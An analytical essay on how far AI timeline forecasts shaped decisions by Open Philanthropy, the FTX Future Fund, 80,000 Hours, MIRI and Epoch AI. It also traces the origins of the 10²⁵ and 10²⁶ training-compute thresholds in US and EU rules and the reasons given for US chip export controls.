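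Karnofsky, Shah and Shlegeris all discussed which scenarios the grants were for, but none said how much more Open Philanthropy would have spent with a median forecast of 2035. Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports count as *read*, since staff commissioned and discussed them. If Shah is right, their *counterfactual influence* on the choice of technical grants was probably small. The discussion contains almost no evidence about their influence on total spending.

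The main sources all have a stake in the answer. Karnofsky was defending his own decisions, Shah had worked at the Berkeley centre launched with Open Philanthropy's funding, and Yudkowsky's institute had wanted more money than it got.

### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky did not accept that planning for the possibility of short timelines cleared Open Philanthropy of blame. He replied to Shlegeris that this depends on what would have happened without the organisation. He suspected that only ChatGPT had made people take the danger seriously, and that the influence of Open Philanthropy's views did harm afterwards. Shlegeris took this to mean that his claims about the grants would not change Yudkowsky's mind even if they were correct.

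Yudkowsky also argued that a funder's beliefs affect research even when nobody applies them to a particular grant. If applicants know that a funder thinks AI is distant and probably survivable, those who agree will apply, and others will learn what not to say. Grant files would not show this kind of influence. Shah offered some evidence against it. When he was at the Berkeley centre, an Open Philanthropy employee refused to tell him their view on a question because they didn't want grantees to adopt it. He acknowledged that some researchers might have conformed anyway, and that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy. He attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money.

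Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy said they took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They worried that others would hear that AI was important but miss the warning that it was dangerous. If this memory is accurate, people near the organisation did take shorter timelines seriously, as Shlegeris said, but the organisation did not publicly back them, which was the other part of Yudkowsky's complaint.

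Yudkowsky had also blamed Oxford's effective altruists, and the evidence against him there is firmer. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord ran an exercise with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which eight people drew their probability curves for the arrival of artificial general intelligence without seeing one another's. Ord told Yudkowsky in reply that their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle estimate is 2034, much sooner than 30 years away. However, these were private estimates, and they don't show who controlled any funding.

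Yudkowsky suggested that the wish to please a funder might explain why superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had low expectations of AI. A participant objected that anyone trying to match Open Philanthropy's opinion would have guessed far higher than they did. In 2022 the superforecasters had predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost $100 million, whereas Cotra had predicted runs of $1 billion by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that the forecasters might have sensed an unstated demand for disagreement in only one direction, but conceded that they might have made an honest mistake.

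### The worldviews contest

Yudkowsky's evidence for the hidden demand was a 2023 contest in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI timelines and risk. He said it had predictably given all the money to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk.

He was right about the direction. Of the two essays that shared first prize, one argued that interest rates showed financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to slip suddenly out of control. In the comments on the announcement, an Open Philanthropy staff member said it was unsurprising that the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the staff, because the judges had wanted the best challenges to the organisation's views, and added that the essays had not changed the judges' views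 much. A reader then asked Open Philanthropy to say this at the top of the announcement, because the organisation seemed to be deciding that the problem was less urgent just as it became critical.

The staff member's explanation is incomplete, because an essay arguing that AI was closer and more dangerous than Open Philanthropy believed would have challenged its views just as much. The winners could have been one-sided because the judges were biased, because few good essays argued the other side, or because entrants assumed that a challenge meant scepticism. The losing essays would help to show which. The winning essays barely changed the judges' views, so the prizes are poor evidence that longer timelines determined the grants. The prizes may still have affected what outsiders thought Open Philanthropy wanted to hear.

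### Limits set by the donor

From about 2023, a constraint unrelated to any forecast also limited Open Philanthropy's AI grants. In the podcast interview *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure argued that Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures had become more concerned about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. Habryka said Open Philanthropy staff could then recommend only projects that were obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because they had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The interviewers cautioned that the account was one-sided.

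Muehlhauser, whose 2016 study of timelines had concluded that people knew very little about them, was by then working on AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy. In late 2024, he confirmed in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre policy advocacy. He said that other donors had money for such work and that good proposals were scarcer than money.

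He also said that most of the AI funding had gone to developing talent and to basic research, including Epoch AI's, rather than to advocacy for specific interventions, because staff did not know how large the risks were, which were the most worrying or when the worst might arrive. The stated reason was uncertainty rather than a median forecast. A much shorter timeline could also change the spending on talent, because training people takes years. A five-year doctorate contributes little if transformative AI arrives in three.

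## Which other funders and research groups changed course?

People arguing over Open Philanthropy relied heavily on memory, but some other organisations wrote down their forecasts and reasons when they chose or changed a strategy. Their statements make it easier to tell how much timelines contributed to the decision, although each organisation was also justifying itself to its supporters.

### The Future Fund puts a price on its forecasts

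The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and AI was one of its top priorities. In September 2022 Beckstead, Karnofsky's former colleague at Open Philanthropy, announced prizes for anyone who could change the fund's forecasts. He thought it quite possible that the work on AI was "a misguided sideshow", that the fund should concentrate on AI even more, or that it was tackling the wrong parts of the problem. He wrote that finding out would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

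His questions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He would count AGI as developed once AI systems transformed the world as profoundly as they would if they could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Proposition | Published probability | $500,000 prize for moving it to | $1.5 million prize for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
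| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

These were Beckstead's personal betting odds, and he cautioned that his colleagues and the fund's donors might not share them. He took much of his reasoning from Open Philanthropy's research. He found Carlsmith's estimates reasonable, if perhaps a little low overall, and said he would probably change his mind if someone showed that the premises deserved very different numbers. He also cited a 2021 report by Davidson that gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. But he endorsed his overall distribution more strongly than the reasoning behind it, so an entrant could have refuted part of that reasoning without changing the distribution.

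The thresholds were slightly lower for sceptics. To win $500,000, an entrant arguing that AGI was further away had to cut Beckstead's odds of AGI by 2043 by a factor of about 2.3, while one arguing that it was closer had to raise them by a factor of about 3.3. Beckstead said he required large shifts in either direction because they would be easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for the fund's work.

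The prize resembles a *built-in trigger* because a written rule tied a payment to a change in a probability, but the rule did not specify which grants the fund would cut if the 20% probability fell to 10%, or add if it rose to 45%. The fund would also decide for itself whether it had changed its mind. As a check, the forecasting company Good Judgment was to choose a panel of superforecasters, who would have no say over grants but could recommend an award of $200,000 or more if they thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the large prizes.

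FTX went bankrupt in November, before the contest closed, and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, said the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. The fund had cited the forecasts as a basis for its interest in AI, but there is no way to know whether a good essay would have redirected its money. Open Philanthropy reused two of the three questions, almost unchanged, in its 2023 worldviews contest, with $225,000 in prizes for six winning entries.

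### 80,000 Hours narrows its work

80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do as much good as they can. In March 2025 it decided to put its new efforts into helping people work on the risks of AGI. According to 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They didn't give a probability, so it is unclear how much later their forecast would have had to be for them to keep the old strategy.

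They also gave reasons that depend less on the date. They saw a chance to influence AI before governments and companies settled on laws and norms, and thought they could help more people take that chance. They had too few researchers and writers to cover AI safety well along with everything else.

The change affected some programmes more than others:

- Writers would stop producing articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, and researchers would do little or no work on careers in other areas.
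- The podcast, which had covered a variety of topics, would have a much higher bar for episodes that did not help with AGI.
- Career advisers had already been giving priority to people interested in AI risk.
- The job board would keep listing other jobs but be more selective about them.

The new timeline could explain why 80,000 Hours stopped dividing its attention in 2025, but not why it ranked AI as the most pressing problem, which it had done since 2016. Funding may also have influenced the change. According to the encyclopedia article *80,000 Hours*, the organisation's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which had donated more than $20 million up to 2025. But that funder, under its earlier name, had also made AI a priority in 2016, so its views alone don't explain the timing.

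The timeline therefore counts as a *stated basis*, and probably had some *counterfactual influence* on when the organisation narrowed its work. Staff said they would look for signs that the strategy was going wrong. A forum user, untanglerfish, wanted 80,000 Hours to commit to returning to its broader work if AI investment fell below a set amount, or if models failed a set benchmark by 2030, with the exact figures still to be decided.

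### MIRI changes strategy more than once

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has for years expected AGI sooner than most organisations have. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI reported that its research staff had moderately raised their probability of AGI before 2035, though they still gave a medium-to-high probability to its arriving later. One reason was that AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players using existing methods and no major new idea, which suggested that AI might need fewer breakthroughs to match people at other tasks. Staff also pointed to growing investment and to the number of leading groups that had made AGI their stated goal.

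They concluded that relationships with existing AI groups such as OpenAI and DeepMind mattered more, because new groups had less time to appear. They also concluded that research had to produce useful results sooner and that AGI was more likely to resemble the machine learning systems of the day.

MIRI acknowledged that it had already been moving in both directions for other reasons. For example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016, had led it to spend less time on outreach to AI researchers in general and more on working with people it knew at the large laboratories. MIRI claimed only that it was now moving faster and with more confidence. The claimed counterfactual influence is therefore on the pace of the change and not its direction, which makes the claim more believable.

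Money may have helped too. In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2017) said that in 2015 it had wanted to try several research programmes once it could support a larger team, and that it was now going ahead because its view of the strategic landscape had changed. By MIRI's own account, 2017 was also its best year for fundraising, thanks to Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency donors. But the spring strategy update already included plans for new research, before staff could know the year's total, so the money explains the size of the later expansion better than it explains the decision to begin.

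In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the new research had "largely failed". He had hoped to find foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. MIRI gave up the project partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment looked. Soares's view of the progress had changed, but he did not report expecting AGI any sooner than before.

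The same update reports that Open Philanthropy, the funder Yudkowsky complained about, gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020. That was more than half of what the institute spent that year. Open Philanthropy's longer timelines may have limited its support for MIRI, but they had not ended it.

In 2023 MIRI made its largest change, putting policy and public communication ahead of research. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote in a MIRI update (2024) that staff had lost hope of finding a technical solution in time but gained some hope of persuading people. The response to Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had been better than they expected. At a Senate forum, the majority leader had opened by asking attendees, including Bourgon, for their probability of an AI doomsday.

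Timelines mattered less in this decision. Bourgon wrote that MIRI "already had short timelines", though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had led some staff to think AGI would need fewer further advances. In a poll of most MIRI researchers that autumn, the median timeline was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) attributed the change to the other two reasons, pessimism about solving alignment in time and more hope for agreements between governments.

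Reactions to the update also suggest that the date was not the main disagreement. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, thought the institute was better suited to research than to public campaigning, and expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI laboratories than from regulation in the next one to three years. One commenter thought somebody might solve alignment within ten years, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach. That is about the same period as MIRI's median forecast, but the commenter concluded that more people should do research. Another commenter, who defended MIRI, said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought researchers could solve alignment in time.

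A short timeline was therefore part of MIRI's stated basis for the 2023 decision, because "in time" implies a deadline. If AGI had seemed 50 years away, MIRI would have had less reason to give up on research. But it had held short timelines for years while concentrating on research, so they can't explain the timing of the change.

MIRI's new work has since attracted much more money. MIRI reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together with a $3.4 million fundraiser, the gifts roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz's gift is striking if Habryka was right that concern for Moskovitz's reputation had narrowed Open Philanthropy's grants two years earlier. MIRI did not report his reasons, and giving to a group with short timelines doesn't show that he shares that view.

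### Epoch AI and Kokotajlo's spreadsheet

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who thought the AI industry needed more evidence and less hype. After the success of their 2022 paper on training compute, they founded an organisation to do more such research. The paper is the *stated basis* for that decision, but the founders cited its success rather than its predictions, and could have given the same reason if it had found a slower trend. The volunteers were already collecting data together, and Open Philanthropy had funded the lead author, so some of the work would probably have continued anyway. Epoch AI has since maintained databases of AI chips and data centres and studied whether developers can keep scaling up models until 2030.

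Yudkowsky blames Cotra's report for long timelines, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, used it to reach a short one. He recalled in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he had changed each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. He believed that transformative AI would need substantially less compute than she had assumed, and worried that the requirement would fall faster than she had assumed too.

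He nevertheless thought everyone should derive their timelines from some version of her model. He compared it to a climate model, and compared other methods to extending a line through past temperatures. He argued that someone who thought data would hold AI back more than compute could still use the model by entering a higher requirement and a different rate of decline.

In the simplified model given earlier, a requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP, Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, gives a date of 2030. A requirement of 10³⁷ FLOP, with the long-horizon anchor's halving time and limit, gives 2050. Both requirements are within the range of her anchors. A participant in the discussion objected to this flexibility, asking why the method's users did not admit that they started with an intuition and then looked for parameters to suit it.

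Kokotajlo replied that he thought it had happened the other way round, and that experimenting with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. He said he used models to express and refine his intuitions, and sometimes to change them.

The model did not determine Kokotajlo's date, as the objection says, but it could still have affected him, because someone who has to put a number on every parameter may find that their beliefs imply an earlier date than they had assumed. But in Muehlhauser's experience, changing one part of someone's model rarely changed their overall estimate. The only direct evidence about Kokotajlo is his own recollection several years later.

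Cotra's report clearly counts as *read* in Kokotajlo's case, but its connection to anything he then did is weaker. He regards his work on short timelines as building on hers, but another participant flatly disputed this. He said that *AI 2027* was inspired by the success of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he had published in 2021 and left unfinished.

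## How did training-compute measurements enter law?

Epoch AI's founders counted the operations needed to train AI systems, and by the end of 2023 governments had made the same count a legal test. President Biden signed the first compute threshold, 10²⁶ operations, in October 2023. In December, European Union negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ for the AI Act. Researchers clearly supplied the unit, but it is much harder to document that they also supplied the threshold values.

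| Rule | Date | Threshold (operations) | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Developers report to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Agreed December 2023 | 10²⁵ | Regulators presume "systemic risk", which brings extra duties | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | 10²⁶, plus a cost of at least $100 million | Safety testing | Vetoed |
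| AI Diffusion Framework | January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Export rules for "controlled models" | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 2025 | 10²⁶ | Published safety plans and incident reports | Law |

### Why governments counted operations

The two best-known studies of training-compute trends estimated different growth rates. *AI and Compute* (2018), by Amodei and Hernandez for OpenAI, estimated that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, while a 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues estimated six months. If a legislature sets a threshold at ten times the compute of today's largest model, developers would reach it in about 11 months at the first rate and 20 months at the second.

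A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, gives a later estimate that training compute grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024. It also reports that researchers in 2018 expected this growth to end between 2022 and 2028. Researchers who repeated the analysis in 2022 with more data expected it to end between 2030 and 2040.

These trends matter to a regulator only if compute predicts what a model can do. The evidence that it does comes from *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities improve less evenly. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped well above chance. Advocates of thresholds took such jumps as a reason to examine large models closely,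 since a developer may not know in advance what the next one will do.

Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to calculate training compute. One is to multiply the model's active parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. The factor is six because running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and correcting the parameters takes about four more. By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, would have needed about 15.6 trillion tokens to reach its estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

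The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the share of top speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, they would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 18 days and 10²⁶ in about six months. For models with both estimates, the two differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, far less than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

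### Who chose 10²⁶?

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) focused mainly on what models could do. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Officials couldn't apply that definition without test results. The compute figures were meant to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions.

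By then scholars and AI laboratories had endorsed compute thresholds. The best-documented way they entered the order is through the RAND Corporation, a think tank. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, noted that RAND's president had acknowledged helping the White House draft the order. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4, which contains the reporting rules. He also claimed that the order adopted all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, saying it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

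Cruz opposed the order, which he considered a plan for censorship, and he was writing to ask RAND to explain its role, not to report the findings of an inquiry. Even so, his letter doesn't attribute the 10²⁶ figure to RAND or to any particular analysis, and neither does DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), which relays Politico's account. RAND's advice therefore counts as *read*, but nobody has published the calculation behind the number, if there was one.

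The advisers and the people who measured compute shared a funder, Open Philanthropy. According to Cruz, it gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk and had also funded the 2022 trend study's lead author. This makes it more likely that RAND knew the data well, but it doesn't show how anyone got from the data to 10²⁶.

The American threshold was about twice the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra (about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP), the largest model of 2023 in the data used for the forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Drafters who set a threshold above every known model must expect someone to reach it, so the order depended on compute continuing to grow, whether or not they had a particular forecast in mind.

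With training compute growing by a factor of four to five a year, a model trained with twice as much compute as Gemini Ultra should have appeared within about six months, but it took longer. The largest documented model of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, used slightly less compute than Gemini Ultra. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The general threshold may therefore never have applied to a publicly available model. It could still have led to reports, because developers had to notify the government about models they were building.

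California's legislature set a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, explained the choice in *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press report published by KSL. He said developers had already tested existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, so a threshold above those models would exempt systems known to be unable to cause critical harm. His stated reason therefore relied on measurements of existing models, not projections of future ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

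### Who chose 10²⁵?

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold is one-fifth of Gemini Ultra's estimated compute, so it covered models that already existed. A provider whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

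The official documents don't support the claim, made in some accounts of Epoch AI's work, that its data "directly informed" the thresholds. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission says the 10²⁵ threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. It cites Epoch AI for the estimate that training a model that large costs tens of millions of euros, not for the choice of threshold.

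In their study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues say only that legislators "likely" set the threshold to match the most advanced models at the time of drafting. This seems to be an inference from the outside. Two of the four authors, Sevilla and Lennart Heim, had worked on the 2022 trend study, and Sevilla leads Epoch AI. If Epoch AI's data had produced the threshold, they were unusually well placed to know it and had every reason to mention it.

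The Joint Research Centre is not a promising candidate either. It had given scientific advice on the Act since 2020, but it began studying the chapter on general-purpose models only after negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, so that study fails Collier's hoop test. In October 2025 it published a collection of six later, external studies, including the one on compute (Joint Research Centre, 2025).

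Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists consultations for the UK government in 2024/25 and for the EU's AI Office in 2026, both after the European deal. The list can omit work worth less than $30,000, so an earlier conversation or small contract might not appear. Epoch AI says it does not recommend policies, although it may point out what a given threshold would do.

On this evidence, Epoch AI's data is cited in connection with the EU threshold but not given as a basis for it. Negotiators could have arrived at 10²⁵ in at least two other ways. They may have asked AI companies how much compute the leading models had used, or they may have started from the American figure, set about six weeks before their deal, and lowered it to cover existing models.

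The thresholds are *built-in triggers*. Legislators might well have based them on compute without the trend studies, since every developer already has to budget for it. But Erben and colleagues note that developers seldom publish their compute figures. The trend researchers' most important contribution to these laws may be their public estimates, which let outsiders judge which models a proposed threshold would cover.

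### How many models would the thresholds catch?

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He equated the higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, with roughly $100 million spent on one training run, which few American companies had reached. Many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that the French company Mistral had already crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Anthropic stood to be regulated under either threshold.

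Kumar and Manning turned the question into a forecast. Their method has three main steps:

1. They projected the total compute available for AI. One analysis implied growth of 3.4 times a year and historical training data implied 6.3. They gave the first figure three times the weight, which comes to about 4.1.
2. They assigned 40% of that compute to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after.
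3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In that pattern, each tenfold band of model size receives roughly ten times as much compute as the band below it. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the total.

They then drew simulated models from each band until the band's compute ran out, and counted the models above each threshold. By April 2025, about 30 public models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two had exceeded 10²⁶.

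Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts from investment in the largest training run. Its ranges come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario, while Kumar and Manning's are 90% confidence intervals.

| Forecast | Threshold | By | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
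| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

The two forecasts are compatible. If the number of models above 10²⁶ grew steadily between Epoch AI's central estimates, it would reach about 118 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. But both teams relied on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so an error in the database would affect both forecasts.

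Neither forecast gives the number of models the EU will regulate. Some models will never go on sale in Europe, which lowers the count. Kumar and Manning also pointed out that companies that modify someone else's model might fall under the rules, which would raise it. Epoch AI counts all versions of a model from the same original training run as one model, but a regulator might count each version. The choice of what to count makes a large difference. Erben and colleagues separately projected the number of models above 10²⁵ for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ran from 25 models to 2,007.

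The number of companies should grow more slowly than the number of models, since one company can release many models. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice, which explains how providers can comply with the Act, wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. That assumption could hold even if there were hundreds of models, but the AI Office would still have to assess the models.

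Erben and colleagues therefore recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the largest models will use ten times as much in about a year and a half, so raising the threshold once would help only briefly.

A relative threshold would avoid this problem. Kumar and Manning's central forecast is that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. But a company could begin training without knowing whether the law would apply, and a leading laboratory could move the threshold by choosing when to disclose its largest run.

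### Does compute still track capability?

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's nonprofit research division, argued in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, thought the measure had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models.

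The figures on algorithmic progress support Jernite. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 would take a sixteenth as much in late 2026, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European threshold.

Compute used outside the main training run can also improve a model. Pre-training, the first run on a large general dataset, used to account for nearly all training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one later stage of training for Llama 3.1 used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, about 20% of the compute was used after pre-training. Models such as OpenAI's o1 also use more compute to produce each answer, which a training-compute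 threshold does not cover.

A small amount of extra compute can have a large effect. In one experiment, researchers used about 2% more compute to raise a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%. Such models still seem to lack the broad reasoning ability of larger ones, so the result is stronger evidence that compute is a poor measure of particular skills than that it is a poor measure of general capability.

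There is also some disagreement about which compute to count. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier system that taught itself to play Go, used about 540 times as much compute to search for each good move as to learn from it. Whether regulators count the search could matter far more than whether they set the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. The AI Act's recitals include compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by other models. Erben and colleagues would exclude that compute when developers can reuse the data for other models, because it is hard to trace.

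In November 2025 CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that the EU's threshold might quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Defenders mostly concede that thresholds are imperfect. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigned for SB 1047, accepted that thresholds don't capture exactly what regulators want but thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold only as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer study.

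Erben and colleagues add that developers have tended to reinvest efficiency gains in larger models, so the most capable systems may still be those trained with the most compute, even as older abilities require less of it. This supports using a compute threshold to find the most advanced models, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to find every model that can, for example, help an amateur make a weapon. For that purpose, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, and it would soon cover hundreds of models.

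American and European drafters both made some allowance for dangerous models that fall below the general compute thresholds. The Americans set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data, because a specialised model may be dangerous with far less compute. The European Commission can designate smaller models for a similar reason, though officials must first notice that a model is dangerous.

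Even the frontier argument would fail if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones with later training that used little compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledged that this would invalidate compute-based regulation altogether. They saw no sign of this shift in the growth of training compute up to 2024, but admitted that a year earlier they would not have predicted how much DeepSeek would spend after pre-training.

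### What outlasted the executive order

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended its reporting requirement. The Diffusion Framework, one of the Biden administration's last acts, would have kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in federal rules, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May.

The EU set its threshold in legislation, so it didn't depend on who held office in Washington. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The AI Act also allows updates to the threshold as technology changes.

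In the United States the approach moved to the states, and California, New York and Illinois now have laws with compute thresholds. Wiener, who wrote both California's SB 53 and the bill Newsom had vetoed, kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In 2024 he had defended that threshold by pointing out that it exempted every model then available to the public. By the time SB 53 became law in September 2025, Grok-3 had exceeded the threshold.

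## Did forecasts shape chip export controls?

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit how much compute developers in China can buy by requiring a government licence to export the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In the rule's text, the government justified this by pointing to what the Chinese state was already doing with such technology. Three officials who worked on the controls have since said that they were also thinking about how AI was likely to develop.

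### The reasons given in 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covers high-performance chips, computers that contain them, items for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. Officials would presume against granting most licences for the chips. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems, design and test weapons (including nuclear ones) and monitor its citizens. It called these "immediate concerns" and cited urgency as its reason for imposing the equipment controls without first inviting public comment.

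The rule contains two statements about the future. The first is that China had announced its intent to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is a Chinese goal, not an American forecast. The second is a forecast from the US intelligence agencies' 2021 threat assessment that China would at least double its stockpile of nuclear warheads within a decade. The bureau wanted to limit China's development of AI for harmful uses, but it did not predict what AI systems would be able to do, or when.

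Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a broader reason. The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but Sullivan (2022) argued in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer, called the speech "transformational" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. But Sullivan's forecast was very general. He expected computing, biotechnology and clean energy to matter most over the coming decade, and he mentioned AI as one part of computing. He also argued from the recent restrictions on Russia, which he thought had shown that export controls could wear down an adversary's army.

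Sullivan's speech explained a policy that was already under way. News of restrictions on Nvidia's and AMD's high-end chips had come out two weeks earlier, on 1 September, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, defended the rule later that October in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He said the bureau's actions were "purely about national security", citing sensors, radar, precision-guided weapons and the AI that China was already using against its own people. He denied that the bureau wanted to destroy China's economy. When a questioner from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested that the rule might hurt China's economy more than its military, Estevez replied that he might consider such effects, but that national security would outweigh them.

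### What officials said afterwards

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that computing power would decide who led in AI, he said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025. The strongest technical evidence was a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and GPT-3 added more that May. He said this was enough to convince him and others who were about to join the administration. He named Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins as members of the small group that arrived in 2021 with this view. They spent two years getting the controls into place.

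Someone could accept the group's forecast whether their median timeline for AGI was 2035 or 2080. Buchanan was betting that scaling laws, which are measured relationships, would continue to hold, so that a country with more compute would have better AI. He also said that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", because nuclear weapons and codebreaking were reason enough.

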